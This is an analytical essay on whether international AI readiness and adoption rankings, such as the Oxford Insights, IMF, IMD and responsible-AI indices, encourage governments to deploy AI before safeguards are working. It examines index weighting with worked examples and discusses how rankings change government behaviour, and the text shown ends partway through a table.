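# Do international AI readiness rankings push governments toward hasty deployment?

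## Country rankings of AI and the charge against them

AI readiness rankings order countries by their estimated capacity to use artificial intelligence (AI). Consultancies, universities, business schools and international organisations publish them, usually once a year. Related rankings order countries by how much AI their people and firms already use, or by how well their governments protect people from its misuse. Stanford University published its first AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field, in late 2017, and several others followed, as Puerta Pereira recounts in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*. By March 2026, *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) had ranked 31 countries by their preparation for machines that might be able to feel. It described the older indices as sharing one method, which combines several groups of indicators into a score and ranks countries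 by it.

The rankings attract news coverage. IMD, a business school in Lausanne, published its *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* on 11 November 2026. The next day, Saudi Arabia's state news agency publicised the kingdom's fourth-place rankings for carrying out its national AI strategy and for corporate use of AI, in a story Arab News ran as *Saudi Arabia achieves leading positions in AI indicators* (2026). Switzerland had dropped from third to ninth overall. Netzwoche's *Schweiz verliert im KI-Ranking an Boden* (2026) reported the decline in its headline and explained further down that IMD had changed its method, so comparisons with earlier years call for caution.

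Critics argue that attention to these rankings does harm because a government that wants a higher place next year will use AI in tax offices, welfare agencies and police forces before anyone has tested it properly or given people a way to appeal. Part of that argument depends on how compilers build a ranking.

### From indicators to a rank

Publishers base such a ranking on a composite index, a single score that combines many indicators. Composite indices are much older than AI rankings. The standard manual, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), cites a 2006 review that found more than 160 of them.

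The compiler starts by choosing indicators, such as the number of AI graduates or the quality of broadband. These come in different units, so the compiler rescales each one to run from 0 to 100. A common way of doing so, which the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* describes, uses the lowest and highest values that any country has:

scaled score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

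The compiler then gives each indicator a weight, which is its share of the total score. The compiler multiplies each scaled score by its weight, adds up the results for each country and sorts the countries by their totals. In larger indices, the compiler groups the indicators into pillars, calculates a sub-score for each pillar and combines the sub-scores into the total.

Three invented countries show how much depends on these choices. Each cell gives the raw value and then the scaled score.

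| | Arden | Belmar | Corvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministries using AI | 80% → 100 | 50% → 50 | 20% → 0 |
| AI graduates per 100,000 people | 40 → 100 | 30 → 50 | 20 → 0 |
| Government AI systems that have passed an independent test | 10% → 0 | 70% → 75 | 90% → 100 |
| Total, three indicators weighted equally | 66.7 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| Total, two pillars weighted equally | 50 | 62.5 | 50 |

With three equal weights, Arden comes first, although nine in ten of its government's AI systems have passed no independent test. Its lead on the other two indicators makes up for its zero on testing. The European Commission's guide calls this compensability and advises compilers to decide whether to allow it. If a compiler instead groups the same indicators into two equally weighted pillars, "capacity" for ministries and graduates and "safeguards" for testing, then testing counts for half of the total instead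 of a third, and Belmar comes first. The ranking changes even though the data are the same and both compilers could truthfully claim to have used equal weights.

Another compiler might find test records too hard to collect and drop that indicator. Arden would then score 100, Belmar 50 and Corvia 0, and Arden's government would earn no points for its spending on testing. The OECD handbook lists this among the dangers of composite indices, which may lead to inappropriate policies if compilers ignore the parts of performance that are hard to measure. It is much harder to establish from abroad whether an appeal office works than to count graduates.

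Rescaling adds further pressure because a country's score can fall when another country improves. If Corvia raises its share of ministries using AI from 20 to 50 per cent, Belmar, also at 50, becomes joint lowest on that indicator, and its scaled score there falls from 50 to 0. With three equal weights, Belmar's total drops from 58.3 to 41.7, although nothing in Belmar has changed. Compilers can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, but a country whose score stays the same still loses places when others overtake it.

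### What the publishers measure, and who they are

The publishers of these rankings use their terms loosely. "Readiness" usually means the capacity to use AI, though each index defines this in its own way. Oxford Insights, a consultancy that advises governments, used to define it as a government's ability to bring AI into public services. In the eighth edition of the firm's index, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) broadened this to a government's ability to use AI to benefit the public, including in schools, hospitals and the wider economy. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) prefers the term "preparedness", which has a similar meaning but applies to a whole economy. According to Puerta Pereira, the IMF bases its score on factors such as internet access, schooling, labour-market rules and tariffs, few of which are specific to AI.

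Adoption, unlike readiness, is how many people, firms or offices actually use AI, however well they use it. A country can have high readiness and low adoption, or the reverse. Microsoft, which sells AI products, publishes adoption estimates by country.

Maturity is the least settled of these terms. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) has an AI Maturity Matrix that compares an economy's readiness with its exposure, meaning how much AI is likely to affect the sectors the economy depends on. IMD's AI Maturity Index covers 300 large companies and no countries, according to IMD's *Companies leading in AI adoption use it as a catalyst for reinvention* (2025). Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) uses the term "vibrancy", which covers research, investment and talent, among other things. These differences matter to anyone who quotes a rank. TelecomLive's *India's AI ambition risks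 outrunning its readiness* reports that Oxford Insights recently ranked India 27th in the world, while Stanford ranked it among the top three.

A smaller group of indices focuses on protecting people. The best known is the Global Index on Responsible AI. Its second edition compares 135 countries, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, grades 80 countries on twelve questions about human rights and democratic values.

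| Index | Who stands behind it | What it covers | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights, a consultancy with government clients | 195 countries; governments' capacity to use AI for the public | Yearly |
| AI Preparedness Index | IMF, which its member states finance | 174 countries; infrastructure, skills, innovation, regulation | Nominally yearly; 2023 is the latest listed update |
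| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford HAI, a university institute | 36 countries; research, economy, talent, policy | Yearly |
| World Digital and AI Ranking | IMD, a business school that sells executive courses | 70 economies; statistics and a survey of executives | Yearly |
| AI Maturity Matrix | BCG, a consultancy with government clients | More than 75 economies; readiness and exposure | 2024 and 2026 |
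| AI diffusion estimates | Microsoft, a seller of AI products | Share of people who use AI | Repeatedly since 2025 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Global Center on AI Governance, a research centre | 135 countries; rights, governance, capacities | Two editions so far |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | Center for AI and Digital Policy | 80 countries; policy and practice | Yearly |

Several of these publishers do business with the governments they rank, or would like to. In the 2025 edition, the chief executive of Oxford Insights calls it a privilege to support many governments as they explore AI. BCG invites readers interested in AI for the public sector to contact the experts who developed its matrix. This doesn't prove that anyone has distorted a score, but it does give a firm two reasons to want governments to care about their rank. Ministers may buy advice if they are worried about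 their country's position, or quote the index if they admire it.

### What counts as hasty deployment

The critics' complaint needs a definition that does not treat every quick project as a reckless one. Hasty deployment means putting an AI system into real use before the safeguards its risks call for are working. A case has to meet three conditions:

1. The system is in real use, so that its output affects actual people.
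2. Its risks call for certain safeguards, which may include testing, impact assessment, human review, appeal, audit and legal limits.
3. At least one of those safeguards is absent, or exists on paper and does not work.

In an invented case, a welfare ministry buys a model that scores 400,000 housing-benefit claims for likely fraud, and it suspends payment on the 2 per cent with the highest scores. The system is in real use, affecting 8,000 households, and a family wrongly suspended could lose its home. The ministry therefore needs to know beforehand how often the model is wrong and for whom. It also needs caseworkers who can lift a suspension and appeals that are decided quickly enough to matter. The deployment is hasty because these safeguards are inadequate. Only the supplier has tested the model. Caseworkers may overrule it, but they must defend each decision to the auditors, and few try.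 The appeals office decides 50 cases a week, so if half the suspensions are wrong and those 4,000 households all appeal, the last of them will wait 80 weeks, too long for their legal right to appeal to protect them.

*Why AI readiness rankings are misleading India*, an opinion piece in The Pioneer by a physicist, proposes asking much the same questions of a whole state: whether officials can pause an automated system in a crisis without stopping the service, whether front-line staff can override it without fear of punishment, and whether a named authority answers for any harm it causes.

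Speed alone does not meet the definition. The same ministry could go from contract to launch in four months and still be careful if it tested the model alongside its ordinary checks without acting on its results, published the error rates, had a caseworker confirm every suspension and hired enough appeal staff. Another ministry could take five years and still launch without these safeguards. A minister who announces a "national AI fraud shield" that no office uses has not deployed anything, even if the announcement improves the country's reputation. The definition also excludes a trial on closed files, but it includes a "pilot" that stops real payments.

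People will disagree most about which safeguards a given risk calls for. The question is easier where a law lists them. Elsewhere, the answer depends on how much damage an error does, how many people it affects and how easily someone can undo it. A program that sorts a ministry's incoming mail needs far fewer safeguards than one that stops rent assistance.

### Four premises

Critics differ in how confidently they make the charge. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (2023), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Holland Michel wrote that for many states rising in the AI rankings had become a matter of policy, and warned that a race-like posture could lead states to side-step ethical principles. The physicist in The Pioneer is blunter, writing of the rankings, "Deployment counts as success. Reversal barely registers." Erkkilä (2023), in *Global indicators and AI policy*, made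 the related academic argument that global rankings tie AI policy to existing ideas and institutions of economic competitiveness. That argument concerns the direction of policy more than haste, since a government could follow such a path slowly.

Set out in full, the charge has four premises:

1. AI rankings reward speed over safeguards.
2. Being ranked changes what states do.
3. Governments respond to AI rankings in particular.
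4. The response is deployment before safeguards.

The charge depends on all four premises being true. A reader who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole charge about a 24 per cent chance. The premises also require different kinds of evidence.

Indicator lists and weights can largely show what the rankings reward. The critics are right about an index that gives a country points for each new use of AI and none for checking or withdrawing a system, but not about one that gives serious weight to working safeguards. Publishers' language is a weaker guide. BCG headed its latest release *Execution, Not Ambition, Now Separates AI Economies* (2026), and Gibson (2026), in *Africa moves from AI ambition to action*, reports its view that the speed at which governments turn strategy into action now sets economies apart. Yet a firm can praise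 speed and still award points for safeguards. Iida and colleagues maintain that their measures capture whether countries achieve good outcomes while upholding people's rights, and two of their six pillars are called governance and resilience. The value of those pillars depends on whether they reward safeguards that work or documents that promise them.

The best place to look for evidence that rankings change what governments do is older scorecards in fields such as business regulation, because their effects have had time to show. The most useful comparison is between states that entered a ranking, or fell in one, and similar states that did not. If only the first group changed the conduct that earned points, the ranking probably contributed; if both groups changed together, the cause was something else.

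Even then, a state might react to a score for its business climate and ignore one for its AI. The critics' case would be stronger if governments wrote target ranks into their strategies, made officials responsible for reaching them, or changed a policy soon after a bad result, on the very item that had lost them points. Publicity is much weaker evidence, because a government can advertise a good result without changing a single project. Examples are the Saudi news story and Singapore EDB's *The AI Maturity Matrix*, a page on which the country's investment agency advertises Singapore's place among BCG's top five. Iida and colleagues write that national governments use their index as a key benchmark, but they work for a firm that has an interest in this being true. On the other side, *AI metrics and policymaking* (Sioumalas-Christodoulou and Tympas, 2025) compared global AI metrics with national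 AI strategies and found that the metrics focused on technical and economic matters, while the strategies prioritised broader social and ethical aims. If governments took their goals from the rankings, the two should have matched more closely. The finding counts only a little against the premise, since a strategy's stated aims may have little effect on what ministries buy.

The accusation depends mostly on the last premise, which is also the hardest to prove. The best evidence would be a project file in which officials cite a ranking as the reason for a launch date and then skip a test to meet it. An AI scandal in a country that has risen in the rankings is much weaker evidence, because national ambition could have caused both. When Oxford Insights ranked countries on responsible use of AI in 2020, Biometric Update pointed out in *National ambitions = dodgy AI policy and deployment?* that,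 with one debatable exception, none of the top 15 had strategic ambitions to dominate the world or even their own region.

Governments can also respond to a ranking without deploying anything, by passing a law, writing a strategy or sending the publisher better data. The Global Center on AI Governance finds that laws and strategies are spreading faster than the means to enforce them, which is at least as consistent with that kind of response as with haste. Some harm also has other causes. The physicist in The Pioneer cites a 2022 audit that documented welfare denials in India after authentication failures and data mismatches, but concedes that many such failures predate the wide use of AI risk scoring, and blames rigid institutions. Such harm supports the charge only where someone can trace the decision to deploy to a ranking.

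## What AI rankings reward

The first premise, that AI rankings reward speed over safeguards, is the easiest of the four to test because compilers publish at least part of what goes into their scores. Puerta Pereira sorts most existing indices into two groups, those about developing and adopting AI and those about governing it responsibly. Stanford's AI Index, the Global AI Index from the British news company Tortoise Media, and a Latin American index cover both. If the premise is true, the evidence should be in the first group, where the Oxford Insights index covers the most countries.

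### The Oxford Insights index

Iida and colleagues reissued the 2025 edition in January 2026 with corrected scores, and Oxford Insights still listed it as the latest on its website in late October. They give three reasons for broadening the index beyond public services: those services are only one way AI can help people; AI can do more damage as people use it more widely and for more important purposes, so readiness has to include the ability to limit harm; and governments want advice on all of these roles. If anything, the change shifted the index away from the conduct that worries critics, because a government's own use of AI became one subject among several.

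The scoring changed too. UCLA's *Data Critique*, a review of the firm's data, describes the 2024 edition as 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The 2025 edition has 69 indicators in six pillars. Its report prints each country's pillar scores without the weights, but it also gives total scores for some countries, which is enough to work the weights out. Those in the table below reproduce ten of the printed totals to within 0.01 of a point. For the United States, the calculation is:

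0.10 × 92.50 + 0.25 × 91.77 + 0.15 × 82.50 + 0.15 × 92.87 + 0.25 × 88.16 + 0.10 × 78.28 = 88.37

The printed total is 88.36. The last column of the table classifies the pillars by their definitions in the report, and several pillars mix different kinds of evidence.

| Pillar | Weight | What it covers | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | A national AI policy, resources for it, international cooperation | Documents |
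| AI infrastructure | 25% | Computing power, networks, data | Capacity |
| Governance | 15% | Principles that protect people's rights, and the public bodies and rules that promote them | Documents and safeguards |
| Public-sector adoption | 15% | Trying out and expanding AI in government, online public services | Deployment |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | The AI industry, skilled people, use of AI by firms and researchers | Capacity, with some use |
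| Resilience | 10% | Managing the effects of AI on society, monitoring new risks | Safeguards and documents |

Infrastructure, industry and skills, which take years to build, account for half of the total score. Governance and resilience together account for a quarter. Public-sector adoption, which a government in a hurry could most easily try to raise, makes up 15 per cent.

Even that figure overstates what a hurried launch would add to a country's score. Part of the pillar measures e-government, or how well a state delivers services online, with or without AI. Estonia, long a leader in digital government, scores 99.63. A new AI system also has to be visible from abroad to count. China scores only 49.02 on this pillar, and Iida and colleagues warn that outsiders have little access to data on what it has deployed, so its place in the index probably understates what it can do.

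However, the critics have a point about the pillar's definition. It calls for governments to expand AI "where AI proves effective", but the evidence it mentions is the quality of online services. A state can have excellent online services and still use a fraud-detection model that is wrong half the time.

### Malaysia and Argentina

Comparing Malaysia and Argentina shows the effect of the weights most clearly. Malaysia ranks 38th and Argentina 56th, even though a plain average of their six pillar scores puts Argentina slightly ahead. Each cell below gives the pillar score and then the points it adds to the total.

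| Pillar and weight | Malaysia | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity, 10% | 80.50 → 8.05 | 73.00 → 7.30 |
| AI infrastructure, 25% | 60.52 → 15.13 | 50.26 → 12.57 |
| Governance, 15% | 78.48 → 11.77 | 84.69 → 12.70 |
| Public-sector adoption, 15% | 64.78 → 9.72 | 71.06 → 10.66 |
| Development and diffusion, 25% | 55.36 → 13.84 | 32.09 → 8.02 |
| Resilience, 10% | 38.33 → 3.83 | 70.03 → 7.00 |
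| Weighted total | 62.3 | 58.3 |
| Plain average | 63.0 | 63.5 |

Argentina leads Malaysia by almost 32 points on resilience, and Malaysia leads Argentina by 23 on development and diffusion. A point on development and diffusion counts two and a half times as much as a point on resilience, so Malaysia's lead adds 5.8 points to its overall score, while Argentina's adds only 3.2.

Malaysia finishes 18 places above Argentina because it has a stronger AI industry and better infrastructure. A critic could cite this as a case of safeguards counting for less, since Argentina does better on both pillars that concern protection. However, Argentina also does better on public-sector adoption. The weights favour economic strength over both protection and government deployment.

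A plain average would not be neutral either. It would raise the combined share of governance and resilience from a quarter to a third just because the firm happened to divide its framework into six parts.

Under the firm's weights, a country can still rise in the ranking by improving protection. If Malaysia matched Argentina's resilience score and nothing else changed, it would rise from 38th to 29th. Countries in this part of the ranking are so close together that ten more points on either resilience or public-sector adoption would take Malaysia to 34th. A minister who wanted to climb would ask which ten points were cheaper. Setting up an office to monitor AI risks might well cost less and take less time than persuading a dozen ministries to use AI. In that case the index would encourage the minister to set up the office, which would make the public safer only if it did its job.

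### Points for documents

Governance and resilience make up a quarter of the score, but this meets the critics' objection only if that quarter depends on safeguards that work. The report defines governance as having clear principles, promoting them through public bodies and practices, and helping organisations comply with regulation. None of the six pillar definitions includes error rates, appeals or the power to switch a system off.

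Some scores on the governance pillar suggest that written principles count for a lot. Saudi Arabia (93.21) and China (91.14) score higher than France (90.00), and Nigeria (78.13) scores higher than Canada (76.85). These results are easier to explain if the pillar mainly measures whether a state has adopted principles and set up bodies to promote them than if it mainly measures whether a person can challenge a decision made by a machine.

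The report's account of sub-Saharan Africa shows the kind of evidence the researchers collect. They counted 14 countries with AI ethics principles in preparation and one, Namibia, that had published its guidelines. Thirteen countries had promised in their strategies to monitor risks, but only four had described in detail how they would assess them. The researchers also recorded that Kenya was the region's only member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya ranks 68th overall and 18th on resilience, ahead of the Netherlands and Finland. Its membership may explain part of its high resilience rank, although joining a network does not by itself make any AI system safer.

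These counts are more informative than a record of who has a strategy, because they distinguish a promise to monitor risks from a method for doing it. But officials may not use the method, and checking whether they do would require looking at individual projects, which is hard to do for 195 countries.

Publishing a strategy makes more difference to a country's rank lower down the list, where many countries have low scores on everything. Higher up, Egypt and Serbia both have full marks for policy capacity but rank 52nd and 40th, while Switzerland ranks 26th with a policy score of 39. Jamaica, which has published a strategy, scores 50 on policy and ranks 99th. If it had only the 23 points of Trinidad and Tobago, which has yet to publish one, it would fall to 107th. That gives a small country a real incentive to write a strategy, which a government can do without deploying anything.

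The responsible-use ranking that Biometric Update discussed was a sub-index that Oxford Insights published alongside its main index in 2020. The *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2024) counted governance towards the main index's government pillar. The 2025 report has no separate ranking of responsible use and covers the subject under its governance and resilience pillars.

The merger affects countries such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which ranks 19th with scores of 97.27 for public-sector adoption and 43.15 for resilience. Two separate rankings would have placed the UAE very high for adoption and in a mediocre position for resilience. Anyone who reads only the combined rank will miss the weak resilience score because the strong adoption score offsets it.

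Oxford Insights' commercial interests do not clearly favour haste. It sells governments help with strategy, delivery and evaluation, so a country with poor governance is as promising a client as one that makes little use of AI. It does have an interest in ranking more things. Its *Cities Integrating AI Into Public Services With No Common Framework* (2026), a press release from October, proposed an AI readiness index for cities, drawing on a study of Abu Dhabi.

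### Measures of use

The critics' description fits measures of AI use much better. Microsoft estimated that 73.3 per cent of people in the UAE and 64.3 per cent in Singapore used AI in the second quarter of 2026. A student who asks a chatbot for a summary counts towards the total even if the summary is wrong, and a safeguard raises the total only if it persuades more people to use AI. Microsoft sells AI, so it benefits when governments treat a higher figure as progress.

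However, these estimates have little to do with hasty deployment by governments. In the welfare ministry example, the claimants were subject to the fraud model but did not use it. Microsoft's figure would rise by at most the few hundred caseworkers who looked at the results, and many of them probably use AI already. A government could raise the figure more by paying for chatbot subscriptions or teaching people to use chatbots. That may bring its own risks, but one person's use of a chatbot does not cost someone else their home.

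The Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026 comes closer to what the critics describe. Google sponsored it, and Public First, a policy and research consultancy, surveyed 3,335 public servants online in ten countries, about 300 in each. The score is a simple average of five dimensions:

- how enthusiastic public servants are about AI
- how much training they have and how confident they feel
- whether they have AI tools
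- whether they feel free to try new uses
- how far AI has become part of their everyday work

If the caseworkers in the welfare ministry used the fraud model every day and liked it, their answers would raise the score. The 80-week queue for appeals would not lower it, because no dimension covers the people affected by the decisions. The training dimension comes closest to a safeguard, since it includes whether staff see a lack of guidance as an obstacle, but the lack of guidance matters there because it discourages use. Google sells AI to governments, and the index treats more use of AI, and more enthusiasm for it, as better.

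The results are also less precise than a ranking makes them look. The ten totals run from 66 down to 42, and the last five countries are within five points of one another. With 300 people per country, sampling error alone can shift the result of a single yes-or-no question by almost six points in either direction. Averaging many questions reduces that error, but it doesn't remove national differences in how readily people give positive answers, and enthusiasm makes up a fifth of the total. The leading country scored 79 on enthusiasm, well above its overall 66. More than half of the respondents worked for local or regional bodies and only 36 per cent for national ones, so a rushed national system would be unlikely to show up in their answers.

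IMD, which scores corporate use of AI alongside more general statistics, falls between the two kinds of index. Executives who fill in the school's survey can tell whether AI is common in business, but they can't easily judge whether a tax office tested its software.

### Indices that score protection

The Global Index on Responsible AI creates nearly the opposite incentives. According to the report on its second edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), its compilers use 17 indicators of AI policy, five of the work of civil-society organisations and 15 of enabling conditions, which they group into five equally weighted dimensions. They also look separately for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, and deduct points from a country's final score if they find any. A deployment can therefore lower a country's rank, which is rare among AI indices.

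The penalty covers only the worst cases. The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for practices it bans, such as harmful manipulation using AI. Deploying a fraud-detection model with too few staff to handle appeals would probably not incur the penalty, although it meets the definition of a hasty deployment.

The rest of the score depends heavily on what governments announce and enact. The methodology, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), gives AI policy a weight of 60 per cent. In the first edition, core team members each distributed 100 points among the pillars, and government frameworks and actions together received 80 per cent. The stated justification for both weightings is the assumption that government policy and regulation are the main cause of responsible AI. The assumption is plausible in the long run, but it means a new law can earn points before anyone has enforced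 it.

The methodology also allows the total to be calculated as either an average of the five dimensions or a weighted average of the three pillars. As with the invented countries Arden and Belmar, this choice can change a country's rank even when the data stay the same.

A third approach combines development and governance in one score. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) describes the AI Governance International Evaluation Index (AGILE), which scores up to 40 countries on 43 indicators in four pillars: AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments and the effectiveness of governance. China ranks first in AGILE but 32nd in the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, although both are presented as measures of how well countries govern AI. One difference is that a strong AI industry raises a country's AGILE score, while the other index draws on human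 rights, which a state may neglect even if it regulates AI firms in detail.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a narrower measure of governments' own use of AI. *Adopting and governing AI in government* scores countries on enablers, guardrails, transparency and use. A country whose ministries bought more AI but neglected guardrails would gain points on one part and miss points on another, which is roughly what critics of the other rankings want. The OECD has no data for Germany or the United States, two of its largest members.

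Its findings also show why the choice of indicator matters. Of the 36 countries with data, 30 have an institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector, and 32 have training programmes to support AI in government, but only 13 offer training on using AI in public services. An index that gave a point for any training programme would rate 89 per cent of these governments as prepared, while one that required training on using AI in public services would rate 36 per cent as prepared. The OECD's *Digital governments at a turning point* reports a similar pattern in digital government more widely, with progress concentrated in strategies, frameworks and enabling conditions, and governments less consistent in applying them.

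The OECD is also developing a broader score, the OECD.AI Index. A technical paper on the index (OECD, 2026) sets out 28 indicators of how well countries carry out the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which their governments have endorsed. Unlike a technology company, the OECD doesn't sell AI, but it scores the member states that finance it, so it has reason to avoid embarrassing them.

### How far the indices agree

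If the indices all rewarded the same conduct, they should rank countries similarly. Levy Yeyati, an economist at Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires, tested this by correlating the scores of seven indices. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.

| Pair of indices | Correlation |
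|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise Media and Stanford's vibrancy tool | 0.88 |
| AGILE and IMF | 0.72 |
| AGILE and Oxford Insights | 0.50 |
| IMF and Stanford's vibrancy tool | 0.32 |
| Tortoise Media and the OECD's Going Digital index | 0.05 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford's vibrancy tool | −0.44 |

The average is 0.47 for the first five indices he compared and 0.33 once he adds AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI. A country's rank can differ widely between indices, so a government that wanted to follow the rankings would first have to choose one. India ranks 4th in Stanford's tool and 65th in the IMF's index, and Estonia's best and worst ranks are 30 places apart.

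The correlation of 0.93 helps test the first premise. Little in the IMF's index is specific to AI, and nobody can raise a score there by launching an AI system. The 2023 Oxford Insights index, which Levy Yeyati used, ranked countries almost identically, so rushed projects are unlikely to have had much influence on its results either. He also finds that scores in both indices rise with income. He estimates that a country with twice another's income per person tends to score about five points higher in the Oxford Insights index. A few countries' positions may still depend on newer projects, but haste is unlikely to explain much about who ranks at the top.

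The last figure in the table calls for caution, though critics may find it more attractive because it seems to show that the countries with the liveliest AI sectors protect people worst. Stanford HAI says a panel of experts set the weights for its vibrancy tool, which covers only 36 countries, whereas the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI covers 138. Levy Yeyati could compare only the countries that appear in both, and he warns that correlations from samples of different sizes are not directly comparable. The indices also date from different years.

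His own appendix gives stronger reasons to doubt the figure. Among the five countries whose vibrancy scores he prints, the United States has by far the highest, 75 out of 100, and it also ranks 5th on responsible AI. Across those five countries, the correlation between the two indices is about +0.2. The appendix also gives two correlations between parts of the Stanford tool and parts of the responsible-AI index, and both are positive (0.37 and 0.28). The −0.44 could still be correct, since the other countries could differ, but it is too weak a basis for any conclusion about safeguards until someone repeats the calculation.

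Even a reliable negative correlation would be weak evidence about incentives. Countries with a lot of AI activity might tend to have weaker protection although no country could gain vibrancy points by weakening its own. The index would cause haste only if weakening protection raised a country's score.

The correlations between the indices' governance scores are more informative. The governance score in the Global Index on Responsible AI has a correlation of 0.79 with Oxford Insights' governance and ethics score, and 0.78 with the IMF's regulation and ethics score. The readiness indices therefore measure much of what a specialised index of protection measures, which weakens the claim that they leave out safeguards altogether. However, all three scores may reflect similar counts of laws and policies. AGILE is the only one of the seven indices with a pillar for governance effectiveness, and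 that pillar has a correlation of 0.04 with the Global Index on Responsible AI's score for government frameworks. The comparison covers at most 40 countries, and effectiveness is hard to measure, but the result suggests that the AI laws a country has are a poor guide to how well it governs AI.

### The opposite complaint

Levy Yeyati thinks AI indices reward deployment too little. In his view, they favour formal strategies and patents because these are easy to count, and they overlook countries that deploy useful technology without much paperwork. His examples include mobile money in Kenya, AI services for farmers in India and community health technology in Brazil. Uruguay has some of the best online public services in Latin America but gets modest scores, he argues, because the indices give so much weight to research and patents. He adds that many Latin American projects go unnoticed because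 the documents are in Spanish or Portuguese.

His examples don't all support him equally well. Mobile money is more a success of digital technology than of AI, so a compiler could reasonably leave it out of an AI index. His argument about Uruguay fits the Tortoise and Stanford indices better than the current Oxford Insights index, where the country scores 83.22 for public-sector adoption and only 31.19 for development and diffusion. The heavy weight on industry and skills holds Uruguay back in that index.

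His complaint about strategies is also somewhat weaker now that Oxford Insights has changed its weights. Policy capacity now makes up a tenth of the total score, less than public-sector adoption. But as Jamaica and Kenya suggest, documents still matter in the lower half of the ranking and probably within the governance and resilience pillars. He is closer to the truth about the broad readiness indices than the critics who say these indices reward speed. A government looking for quick points on them would do best to publish a strategy, adopt principles and appoint someone to oversee them.

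The measures that do reward use are mostly newer, and companies that sell AI back two of the most prominent. Such measures would become more common if compilers followed Levy Yeyati's advice to give more credit for deployment. His suggested indicators include the percentage of public services that use AI. He also wants compilers to track discrimination in real applications and the enforcement of people's rights, which would balance the credit for deployment. But the percentage is much easier to collect than either of those, and a compiler who added only that indicator would give the welfare ministry credit for its fraud model as soon as it was in use, whether or not it discriminated.

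## How being ranked changes what a government does

Points for deployment affect the public only if officials change what they do to earn them. Social scientists use the term reactivity for the way people and institutions act differently because someone is measuring them. The idea began as a worry about research methods, since workers who know they are being timed may speed up and spoil the observation. In *Rankings and Reactivity*, the sociologists Espeland and Sauder (2007) applied it to public rankings, interviewing staff at American law schools, which the magazine U.S. News & World Report ranks every year.

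### What law schools did about their rank

Espeland and Sauder identify two mechanisms behind reactivity. One is self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a ranking helps make itself true. Suppose two schools are almost equally good, but the magazine ranks one a few places above the other. Strong applicants choose the higher-ranked school, their test scores count towards its next ranking, and the gap grows. The magazine also asks lawyers and academics to rate schools, and raters who know little about a distant school may rely on its rank from the previous year.

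Something similar could happen with IMD's digital and AI ranking, which draws partly on a survey of executives. An executive in Zurich who reads that Switzerland has dropped to ninth may answer next year's survey more negatively, even if the drop came partly from IMD's change of method. This is speculation, but it assumes only that some of the executives surveyed read news about the ranking.

The other mechanism, commensuration, reduces different things to one scale. A school that trains lawyers for a poor rural region has a different purpose from one that trains future judges. On the magazine's scale, the two differ only in score, and the rural school looks like a worse version of the other. Similarly, a state that has decided to keep automated decisions out of its welfare system can defend that decision as a policy, but an indicator of AI use shows only a low score.

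The schools responded by moving money, redefining jobs and gaming the figures. They spent more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores and on brochures for the people who fill in the reputation survey. Careers staff spent time tracking down graduates to record them as employed. Some schools moved applicants with weak scores into part-time programmes, whose students the magazine left out of its averages. Administrators worked out which components of their rank they could control and set targets for test scores and grades.

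Rankings should affect governments less than they affect law schools. One magazine dominated law school rankings, and applicants who read it could take their fees to another school. Few people will emigrate over an AI readiness score, and a minister who dislikes one index can quote another. If rankings do put pressure on governments, it has to come from people other than residents who might leave.

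### Who presses a government to climb

Kelley and Simmons (2019), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, call these rankings global performance indicators, meaning regular public ratings or rankings of states, published in the hope of influencing those states. The publishers include international organisations, campaign groups, private firms and states. Kelley and Simmons think such indicators are powerful partly because they frame an issue and extend the publisher's authority. The title "readiness index", for example, implies that AI is coming and that countries differ only in how well they have prepared. But they emphasise repeated comparison most, because it makes governments worry about their reputation. Officials can prepare for the next edition of an annual ranking, whereas a critical report may embarrass a minister for only a week.

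Rankings can also put pressure on governments through domestic politics. An opposition politician doesn't need to understand how a fraud-detection model works to ask why a neighbouring country ranks 20 places higher. Journalists and business groups can ask the same question, and a minister can claim credit when the country rises. This pressure arises only if people at home have heard of the ranking and care about it.

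Rankings also influence governments because ministers and senior officials care about their own standing, even if no voter notices the rank. Digital ministers meet at summits and compare programmes. A civil servant whose unit is responsible for a national AI strategy may see the country's rank as a grade for their own work, particularly if a superior has asked for monthly updates on it.

The last channel is influence from outsiders with something to offer, such as investors and donors. A company may use a rank as a shortcut when choosing a country for a data centre, and a donor may use one to decide where to fund training. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) ran a survey experiment on Doing Business, the World Bank's former ranking of business regulation, and found that a country's rank shaped how professional investors saw its opportunities. AI rankings can influence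 a government this way even if investors don't read them, as long as its finance minister believes they do.

These audiences want different things, which affects which part of an index a government will try to improve. The data-centre company cares about electricity and computing power. A donor with a human-rights mandate may look at the governance score. Families who have lost their housing benefit to a faulty model have little influence except as voters, and they are a small share of the electorate. Even if a ranking gives equal credit for deployment and protection, the people who read it may press for only one of them.

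### Ways of responding

A government that feels pressure from a ranking still has to choose how to respond. The table gives invented examples, and its last column shows how each response changes the position of the people affected by the government's AI systems.

| Response | Example | Score | Protection of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
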